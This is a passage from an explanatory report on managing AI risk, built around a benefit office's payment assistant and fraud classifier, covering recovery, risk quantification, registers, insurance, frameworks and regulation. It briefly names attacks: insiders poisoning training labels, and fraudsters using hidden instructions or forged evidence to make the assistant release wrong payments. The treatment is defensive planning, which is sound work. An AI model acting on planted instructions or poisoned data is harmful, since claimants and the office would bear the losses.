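The "yes" for emergency payments depends on how many staff are free. Suppose 60 people apply each working day and each application takes 20 minutes, or 20 hours in total. Two caseworkers working seven hours each can handle 42 applications, so 18 households would still be waiting at the end of the first day and 90 by the end of the week. The office therefore needs a third caseworker. All three must also know the rules that the assistant normally looks up for them, and a yearly practice day without the assistant would test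 whether they do.

Organisations have mostly used this analysis to plan for outages. NIST's *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (2025) extends it to data that someone has disclosed or changed, and to systems that keep running but perform worse. This matters a great deal for AI because staff notice within minutes if the assistant stops, but may not notice for a month if it applies a wrong income limit. Ten wrong payments a day, at €500 each, would cost €150,000 over 30 days with no downtime. For this kind of failure, the office should estimate the cost of each day that the mistake goes unnoticed.

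NIST also advises analysts to assume that a failure will happen at the worst time and to record what each system depends on. For the office, the worst time is probably the last working day before rents fall due. The assistant and the caseworkers may both need the same claims database, and if they do, a database failure would also stop the fallback.

### What it takes to restore an AI system

An AI system that gives wrong answers is harder to repair than a broken server. Staff can replace the server with an identical one, but nobody may know why the AI system is failing. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, setting out what to do with the system while staff look for the cause.

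The office could pause the assistant's automatic payments, as in a rollback of the manuals, but let it keep answering questions if its answers are sound. The plan for the classifier could be random reviews. The plan should also name someone who can make the decision at 7 pm on a Friday.

To restore the classifier, the office needs known good copies of the model file, the past claims, the training code and settings, and the score above which a claim gets a flag. It also needs test claims with known answers to check whether the restored system works. For the assistant, the list includes its instructions, its permissions and the right edition of the manuals.

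The latest copy is often corrupted. Suppose an insider relabels claims in mid-March and the office finds out in mid-September. Last night's backup contains the false labels, and the office has trained six classifiers on them, so a recovery point objective of one day does not help. The office has to go back to the classifier it trained at the start of March, or correct the labels and train a new one. The old classifier is available immediately but was not trained on the past six months of claims, so the office should test it on recent claims before relying on it.

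The office should therefore keep old models and data for at least as long as tampering might go unnoticed. Two years of monthly classifiers are only 24 files. The signed provenance records described earlier would show which classifiers were trained on altered claims.

The office can't keep a copy of the purchased language model, so if a new version fails after the supplier has withdrawn the old one, the office can't go back to it. The office could test a second supplier's model in advance, but the same instructions may work differently there, so caseworkers remain the safer fallback for payments.

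Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays, can also destroy the backups if the intruder can reach them. *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* (Poireault, 2026) describes RAID-AI, a free tool that security teams use to rate their own protection of AI systems, including recovery, from zero to five. The tool doesn't check their answers. A better test of recovery would be to rebuild the classifier on an empty server, using only the offline backups, and time it.

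### How risk matrices can mislead

A business impact analysis describes the effects of a loss but not how likely it is. Many organisations combine impact and likelihood in a risk matrix, a grid with one on each axis and a colour in each cell. Managers deal with the risks in the red cells first.

The mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. They can also give the smaller risk the higher rating.

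Cox didn't just pick badly drawn matrices. He set out three reasonable conditions, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one. A gradual increase in likelihood and impact must not jump from green straight to red. Equally large risks should have the same colour, as far as a grid allows. With three colours and a grid of three by three, only one colouring meets all three conditions. With losses of up to €1 million, it looks like this:

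| | Loss up to €333,000 | €333,000 to €667,000 | €667,000 to €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 67–100% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Probability 33–67% | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Probability 0–33% | Green | Green | Green |

Now suppose the office compares two risks for the coming year:

- A leak of claim files has a probability of 35% and would cost €350,000. It is yellow, and the expected loss is €122,500.
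- A series of wrong payments has a probability of 32% and would cost €950,000. It is green, and the expected loss is €304,000.

The office would deal with the leak first, although the expected loss from the payments is about two and a half times as large. Moving the borders between cells would not solve this problem. On a graph of probability against loss, points with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a larger loss needs a smaller probability to give the same product. The cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so the curve has to cross them. Red and green are the only two colours in this matrix whose ranges of expected loss do not overlap. Green, for example, covers expected losses up to €333,000, while yellow starts at €111,000.

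Matrices do worst with risks like these two, where the more likely one is less costly. Cox found that when impact falls as likelihood rises, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that choosing at random would give better decisions. This pattern is common, since organisations tend to have many small mishaps and a few rare disasters.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, a 2021 paper, argues for replacing matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. Cox recommends only caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating. A matrix can still help a meeting get started, as long as the office writes the estimated probability and loss beside each colour and uses those estimates to set priorities.

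### Multiplying frequency by size

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) replaces the colours with numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk the way actuaries do. FAIR breaks risk down into how often someone tries to cause a loss, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how large the loss is. Multiplying the first two gives the frequency of losses.

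The office could use FAIR to analyse the most expensive failure it fears, in which the assistant releases many wrong payments before anyone stops it. Suppose organised fraudsters make two serious attempts a year and one in five succeeds. That gives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 incidents a year, or two every five years. The office is 90% sure that an incident would cost between €50,000 and €2 million. The lower figure equals a hundred payments of €500, while the upper one would probably include the cost of investigators, lawyers and rechecking thousands of claims.

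The calculation also needs a shape for the losses between and beyond those limits. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows the familiar bell curve. It allows many moderate losses and a few enormous ones, and it never goes below zero. The steps are:

1. Take natural logarithms of the two limits, which gives 10.820 and 14.509. Their midpoint, μ, is 12.664.
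2. Find the spread. On a bell curve, the middle 90% is 3.290 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation, σ, is (14.509 − 10.820) / 3.290 = 1.121.
3. Find the median loss, which is e^μ, or about €316,000. Half of all incidents would cost less than this.
4. Find the mean loss, which is e^(μ + σ²/2), or about €593,000. It is nearly twice the median because of the few very large losses.
5. Multiply the mean by the frequency: 0.4 × €593,000 is about €237,000 a year.
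6. Find the chance that an incident costs more than €1 million. The logarithm of a million is 13.816, which is (13.816 − 12.664) / 1.121 = 1.03 standard deviations above the midpoint. About 15.2% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.
7. Turn this into a yearly chance. Incidents above €1 million occur 0.4 × 0.152 = 0.061 times a year. If incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.061), or about 6%.

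The €237,000 covers only the office's own losses, so it excludes the harm to a tenant who is evicted. It is also not the loss in a typical year, because any given year has a 67% chance (e^(−0.4)) of no incident.

### What simulation adds

Monte Carlo simulation replaces formulas with repeated random draws. For each simulated year, software draws a number of incidents, draws a cost for each and adds up the costs. After 100,000 such years, the office can count how many had losses totalling more than any given amount.

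With the office's figures, the total exceeds €1 million in about 7% of years. This is slightly more than the 6% above because two or three smaller incidents can also add up to a million. In one year out of twenty, the office loses more than about €1.25 million. That figure is more useful than the average for deciding how much money to keep in reserve.

Simulation can also include details that have no neat formula, such as a daily cap on payments or an uncertain frequency. It can link quantities that rise together, which FAIR-style models often treat as independent, according to Jackson and colleagues. Suppose half of all years are bad ones, when fraudsters have a new tool. Those years average 0.6 incidents, at a mean cost of €900,000 each. The other years average 0.2 incidents, at €286,000 each. The averages across the two kinds of year are still 0.4 and €593,000, but the mean yearly loss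 is (0.6 × 900,000 + 0.2 × 286,000) / 2, or about €299,000. Multiplying the two averages understates this loss by about a fifth.

However many years the software simulates, it only works out the consequences of the estimates it receives.

### Linking AI capabilities to risk estimates

One reason those estimates go out of date is that attackers get better AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to connect what AI models can do to the damage they might help cause. It has six steps:

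1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, the lists they suggest give 560 combinations, most of which they discard as implausible or less important.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
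4. Choose indicators of AI capability, usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then revise.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

In the second step, modest changes multiply. If AI doubled the number of attempts on the benefit office and made each one 1.5 times as likely to succeed, incidents would triple, from 0.4 to 1.2 a year.

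*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest relative increase was for phishing (fraudulent messages) by amateurs. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI making attacks more successful or more damaging.

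The estimated damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. Part of that fall seems to come from how the team made the estimates. Human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. The model often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which cut off the largest losses and lowered the average.

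Human and simulated experts both assessed one scenario, which gives some idea of how far to trust the simulated ones. On average, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was far larger, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The results also describe AI that is now more than a year old.

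The method is demanding for an ordinary organisation, since one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. The benefit office could still use the second step and write down separately how many fraudsters it expects, how often each will try and how often they will succeed. The office would then know which figures to reconsider when criminals get better AI.

### Can anyone estimate these numbers?

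Jackson and colleagues report on a 2026 workshop at which 22 experts discussed the problems of AI risk modelling. Murray is one of the paper's authors, so the list comes partly from people who want the approach to succeed. The workshop dealt with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but most of its problems apply to smaller risks too:

- **Sparse and biased data.** Sources differ widely in the damage they report, and incident records often don't show what part AI played.
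- **Connected quantities.** A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might rise and fall together, and one with ten has 45. Most current models assume that there are no such links.
- **A fixed picture.** Most models describe one likely attack on one set of defences, while attackers and defenders both keep adapting.
- **Incomplete coverage.** Models include only some of the possible scenarios, so their totals may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.
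- **No check against outcomes.** Engineers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that these models describe have not happened.

Some participants also doubted that more detailed models would help, because detail built on poor data can give a false sense of accuracy.

The office would face the same shortage of data. Two years without an incident would have a 45% chance if the true frequency were 0.4 a year and a 20% chance if it were 0.8, so they would be only weak evidence for the lower one. Five quiet years would be better evidence, with chances of 14% and 2%, but by then the office will probably have a different assistant and the fraudsters different tools.

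Experts can fill some of the gap if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of their 90% ranges contain the true value. Nobody could test this for the nine experts in the ransomware study because the true values are unknown. Murray and colleagues measured something weaker, whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's also gave wider ranges. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, individual experts scored from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some evidently did not become less certain when they disagreed with the group. Even a high score would not have shown that an expert was right, since the whole group could be wrong. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a quantity to a third of its baseline, apparently after overlooking the baseline figure.

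A small test in the other paper is slightly more encouraging. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. One reviewer is very little evidence, but the result suggests that specialists can at least recognise some bad estimates.

Errors in the office's own estimates would have these effects:

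| Assumption | Mean yearly loss | Yearly chance of an incident above €1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | €237,000 | 6% |
| Frequency doubled to 0.8 | €474,000 | 11% |
| Upper limit doubled to €4 million | €434,000 | 10% |
| Original range, but only 70% likely to contain the loss | €616,000 | 10% |

Doubling the frequency doubles the mean and nearly doubles the chance of a very expensive incident. Overconfidence raises the mean even more. If the office's staff say they are 90% certain of a range when they should be only 70% certain, the bell curve has to be wider, and the rare huge losses raise the mean by a factor of 2.6. Before asking staff for ranges, the office could have them practise on questions with known answers, such as how many claims arrived last March, and count how often their ranges contain the answer.

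Critics can reasonably conclude from this table that €237,000 is not a measurement. Defenders reply that a colour rating is just as uncertain but doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. If one manager puts the frequency at 0.4 and another at 0.8, they can ask whether they disagree about the number of attempts or the share that succeed. Murray and colleagues add that a number can turn out to be wrong. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold is clearly wrong if losses stay flat, while a forecast of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute.

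The defenders have the better argument when the office is comparing options, because it often doesn't need an exact figure. Suppose an extra control would cost €100,000 a year and prevent half of all incidents. It pays for itself if the frequency is above 100,000 / (0.5 × 593,000) = 0.34 incidents a year, or about one every three years. The managers who disagree about whether the frequency is 0.4 or 0.8 would both buy it. If the 90% range is really a 70% range, one incident every eight years is enough to justify the cost. The critics have the better argument if the office wants to promise that its yearly losses will stay below a fixed sum, because that depends on the rare, huge losses it knows least about.

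The workshop's participants similarly expected the field to need several models. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement between the models on which measure helps most may matter more than agreement on the total damage. They also recommend recording the assumption behind each figure, so that someone revises the figure when a new kind of attack or a much stronger AI model appears. For the office, the first figure to revisit would be the success rate of one in five attempts, because a new version of the assistant could change it suddenly.

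## How do the findings become a risk management strategy?

Wrongly released payments cost the benefit office an estimated average of €237,000 a year, according to the analysis of costs. To act on findings like this, organisations use a risk register, which lists each risk, the person responsible for it and what the organisation is doing about it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, recommends feeding the registers kept by technology teams into one profile of all the risks an enterprise faces. Senior managers can then weigh the risk of a faulty AI system against other demands on the same budget.

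### The register entry

The office's entry for wrongly released payments might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Organised fraudsters get the assistant to release many wrong emergency payments before anyone stops it |
| Found through | The attack tree: hidden instructions, forged evidence, altered rules, stolen logins |
| Owner | Head of emergency payments |
| Controls in place | €500 limit on each payment; payments only to accounts in the claim file |
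| Estimate | 0.4 incidents a year; average loss €237,000 a year; 6% yearly chance of an incident above €1 million |
| Risk appetite | Average loss up to €150,000 a year; at most a 5% yearly chance of an incident above €1 million |
| Response | Reduce: pause payments when similar documents arrive from different accounts (€90,000 a year) |
| Residual risk | Average loss €118,500 a year; 3% yearly chance of an incident above €1 million |
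| Limit for claimants | A caseworker decides every paused claim within four hours |
| Signed off by | The director, for 12 months |
| Reopen if | The supplier changes the model, the payment limit rises, an incident occurs, or a paused claim waits more than four hours |

The owner should be someone with the authority and budget to change how the office makes payments. The developer who connected the assistant to the payment function may do most of the repair work, but can't hire staff for weekends or decide how much public money the office may lose.

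### Comparing the risk with the office's appetite

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation's leadership has decided to accept. The office's appetite has two limits because an average can hide rare, very large losses. The current estimate exceeds both, so the owner has to act. If the leadership had written only that it had "a low appetite for fraud", managers could reasonably disagree about whether €237,000 was acceptable.

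The office needs a limit for the total as well as for each entry, because ten risks with average losses of €120,000 a year would each be within the limit but together cost €1.2 million a year. It also needs to note which entries depend on the same language model, since a new version could make wrong payments, leaks of claim files and bad advice all more likely at the same time.

### Choosing a response

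The office can avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. To avoid it, the office would remove the assistant's permission to release money and have caseworkers handle every application by hand, which is slower. The office can't accept the risk as it stands, because the estimated risk is above the office's risk appetite.

The office could buy software that looks for similar documents arriving from different accounts, pauses the payments and alerts a caseworker on call. Suppose this costs €90,000 a year and prevents half of all incidents. It would save 0.5 × €237,000 = €118,500 a year, which is €28,500 more than it costs. It would break even if it prevented 38% of the loss.

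The total saving from several controls is not simply the sum of their individual savings. If a daily cap on payments had already cut the average loss by 40%, to about €142,000, the software would save only €71,000 and cost more than it saved. The office should therefore compare combinations of controls instead of measuring each control against the original €237,000.

### Why claimants' rights need a separate limit

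The calculation works for the office's money, because the office pays for the control and keeps the savings, but not for a tenant who loses her home, because she bears the loss while the office saves the money.

Suppose a different control would also cost €90,000 a year and would prevent the ten wrongful evictions a year assumed in the impact assessment. If the office valued each eviction at €8,000, the prevented harm would be worth €80,000, less than the control costs, and the office would let the evictions happen. But the tenants never agreed to that valuation, and they are legally entitled to their benefit however expensive it is to pay it on time.

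The budget is limited, so €90,000 spent on one safeguard is not available to help other tenants, and no office can reduce the chance of a wrongful eviction to zero. But the office can set a limit on harm to claimants first, and should then choose the cheapest design that meets it. If it can't afford any such design, it should give the system less to do or stop using it.

The limit matters even for a control that seems to concern only money. Tenants who get help from the same debt adviser may send almost identical letters, and the new software would pause their payments. If the office left the on-call post empty at weekends to save money, the software would still stop fraudsters, but honest families whose payments were paused would have to wait until Monday.

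### What contracts and insurance can transfer

A supplier or an insurer can take over part of the financial loss. According to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If the office pays its supplier €120,000 a year, the supplier would cover at most about a fifth of the €593,000 cost of an average incident. The supplier might also refuse to pay anything, arguing that the office chose to connect the model to the payment function.

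The office may get more value from contract terms that help it prevent or contain a failure. Besides the attestations and notice of model changes discussed earlier, it should ask for a deadline for reporting incidents, access to logs, help with investigations and permission to run its own attack tests.

Insurance has gaps too. American Banker reports that since 1 January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for US insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The exclusion is optional, and a European office would have a different policy, but the office should still check the wording at every renewal. General liability insurance mainly covers injury or damage to other people, so the office would probably need a crime or cyber policy anyway to cover money paid to fraudsters.

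The article also cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. There were probably few such cases in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the percentage is a poor guide to how likely any one organisation is to be sued.

If the office did find a policy that paid the first €1 million of every incident, it would still bear an average of about €67,000 a year under the loss distribution used earlier, all from the rare incidents above €1 million. The insurer would pay out about €170,000 a year on average and would have to charge more than that to cover its own costs. The office could probably absorb a €50,000 loss without help, so it would do better to insure only the largest losses, if an insurer will cover them. Neither kind of policy would prevent late emergency payments to families.

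### Signing off the residual risk and reopening the entry

With the new control, the average loss falls to €118,500 a year and the chance of an incident costing more than €1 million falls to 3%, which is within the office's risk appetite. The director then signs a statement that the office accepts this residual risk. The statement should include the assumptions behind the figures, such as the success rate of one in five attempts, so that later readers can tell when those assumptions no longer hold. The director can accept a loss of the office's money but can't waive a claimant's legal rights.

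The sign-off should expire, because otherwise an entry can stay "accepted" for years after everyone who understood it has left. Many of the events that reopen an entry also trigger a review of the threat model. Others concern the organisation itself, such as a new owner, a new exclusion in the insurance policy, or a test in which the control fails.

Incidents also help to test the estimate. If the control works as expected, there should be an average of 0.2 incidents a year. The chance of at least one incident in a year would then be 18%, so one would not be very surprising. The chance of two or more would be less than 2%, so after a second incident within a year the office should repair the weakness that the fraudsters used and also assume that its estimate was too low.

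### What the main frameworks add

An organisation doesn't have to invent this process. Several frameworks describe it, with different aims:

| Framework | Main use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Organising the whole process, including harm to people | Version 1.0, from January 2023; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Setting up a management system for AI that auditors can certify | Published in December 2023 |
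| ISO/IEC 23894 | Detailed advice on assessing and treating AI risks | Published in February 2023; no certification |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Deciding which cybersecurity work to do first | Preliminary draft |
| NIST control overlays | Choosing specific security controls for AI systems | In development |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions. Under "govern", an organisation assigns responsibilities and sets policies. It then describes each system and the people it affects ("map"), tests the system and estimates the risks ("measure"), and chooses responses and records the remaining risk ("manage"). The office's register entry belongs mostly under "manage".

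ISO/IEC 42001 focuses more on the organisation than on any single system. It requires policies, defined roles, internal audits and regular reviews by leadership. A certificate shows that an auditor found these in place, not that the office's classifier treats people on houseboats fairly. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, to AI, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers the impact assessment.

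*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. An organisation would use the profile to decide which outcomes matter most, such as protecting training data, and then use the overlays to pick controls from NIST's existing catalogue that achieve those outcomes.

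Neither is ready yet. The preliminary draft drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), and NIST was still reviewing comments in mid-November 2026. The project roadmap that NIST (2026) presented in May includes a full public draft and a third workshop before the final version. The project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that a presidential order in September told US agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name doesn't mean the profile covers a different technology.

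The frameworks overlap a great deal. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* links 51 weaknesses of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. The office should therefore keep one register and refer to it wherever a framework requires evidence. Such tables do not show whether a control works, however, and some matches are only partial. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, found that 25 of the 72 items in NIST's framework only partly match the controls in a privately published one.

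For the benefit office, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework seems the best place to start because it is free and covers both security and harm to people. A company that sells AI to cautious customers has more reason to pay for ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

### Model risk at US banks

Banks relied on statistical models long before language models existed, and US regulators have had guidance on the risks since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it in April 2026. Two other regulators issued it jointly: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable, but its terms are useful for other organisations too:

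- **Inherent risk** comes from the model itself, including its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. It is high for the office's classifier, whose labels record only the fraud that reviewers found.
- **Exposure** is how much the organisation's decisions depend on the output. The classifier scores 200,000 claims a year.
- **Purpose** is what the organisation uses the model for. A model that affects whether tenants get their rent money matters more than one that predicts the number of phone calls.
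- **Materiality** combines exposure and purpose. A bank gives closer scrutiny to more material models, and may only list and monitor immaterial ones.
- **Effective challenge** is critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed.

The last requirement is probably the hardest for a small organisation. The office's only data scientist who understands the classifier might be the person who built it. The office could borrow a reviewer from another public body, provided the director promises in advance to delay the classifier if the reviewer finds a serious fault.

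The benefit office would have to widen two of the Federal Reserve's definitions. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which might leave out an eviction that costs the office nothing. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so Robodebt, which divided a year's income by 26, would probably have been exempt.

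SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". At the office, it would cover the classifier but not the assistant, even though only the assistant can release money. Banks still have to choose suitable controls for generative and agentic systems under their own risk management.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin issued with the guidance, said the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, published by the consultancy CRA on 9 July, still described the request as planned, and the regulators do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

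American Banker's article argues that regulators were right to drop rules that didn't fit language models, but that not replacing them is dangerous because examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor their AI. Examiners had begun asking about AI during routine visits by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

One of the three regulators has since filled part of the gap. In November, OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners, mainly for generative and agentic AI. It bases the level of risk on the consequences of a failure, how much the system may do alone and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less, since a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this test, the office's assistant would need strict controls even if it ran on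 a much weaker language model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

In the EU, risk management is a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. The benefit office is the provider of its own classifier, which very probably counts as high-risk. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life:

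1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. Estimate those risks, both for the intended use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Add any risks that appear in data collected after the system goes into use.
4. Adopt measures against them, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

The provider has to eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and gives deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. The four-hour limit for claimants belongs in this process, but the €237,000 does not, because Article 9 does not protect the provider's money.

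The Act allows some risk to remain and lets the provider make the first judgement of what is acceptable. This gives an organisation some of the same freedom it has when it scores its own impact assessment. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and monitoring how it works. Some must also carry out the fundamental rights assessment in Article 27.

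The EU postponed most of these duties in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Date | Who has to comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or for public benefits (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules |
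| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Stand-alone systems on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A company could therefore install a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it left the tool largely unchanged. Public authorities can't do this indefinitely because of the 2030 deadline. If the benefit office's classifier is already in use, the office may have until then to comply, but a tenant can still lose her home over an unfair flag in the meantime.

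### Who should own AI risk?

Companies disagree about who should be in charge of AI risk. The consulting firm PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries from May to July 2026, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*. A third of companies had created dedicated AI roles, such as a chief AI officer. Others gave the job to the technology department or the head of information security.

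The survey also found that half of the security and technology executives put attacks on AI systems among their five largest gaps in preparedness, more than for any other threat. Only 39% of the leaders asked had fully formal plans for continuing to operate after a cyber incident, and nearly a quarter were not developing any. The average company had introduced three of seven measures for managing data risks across the whole organisation.

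PwC sells advice on these problems, so it benefits if leaders worry about them. The answers also reflect how prepared executives feel, which may differ from how well their defences would work. Data poisoning was among the AI-enabled attacks that leaders most often put in their top five, although it hardly appears in the incident count described earlier. The figures on missing plans and data measures seem more informative, because a leader can usually say whether a plan exists.

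Organisations have good reasons to set up a separate AI risk function. Few people understand both language models and risk management, and a central team can share the knowledge of those who do with the whole organisation. It can also notice when several departments depend on the same purchased model. Without such a team, the security and legal departments may each assume that the other has checked a new tool.

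Making a separate function responsible for AI risk also creates problems. When the assistant pays a fraudster, the organisation suffers a fraud loss, and the people who know how to investigate fraud work in the payments department. If an AI team owns the risk, the head of payments may stop thinking about it, even though the AI team has no authority over payments. Similarly, the OCC says that its examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk and that banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for it, because AI mostly changes risks they already manage, such as credit and compliance risks.

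PwC's survey records how companies divide the work, but not which arrangement leads to fewer failures. The argument for using existing functions still seems stronger for most organisations, as long as someone keeps track of the risks across the whole organisation. At the benefit office, the head of emergency payments would own the risk of wrong payments, and the head of fraud review would own the risk of unfair flags. One or two specialists could keep the list of AI systems, help the owners with their estimates and challenge the results. They should report to the director, so that neither department head can overrule them. A large bank with hundreds of models may need a department to do the specialists' work, but the business managers should still own the risks.

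Whatever the arrangement, the office needs a named person responsible for each system. American Banker's article suggests testing whether an organisation could name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical work without making a phone call first. A committee can approve the assistant, but a specific person has to respond if it starts paying the wrong people, even outside working hours.
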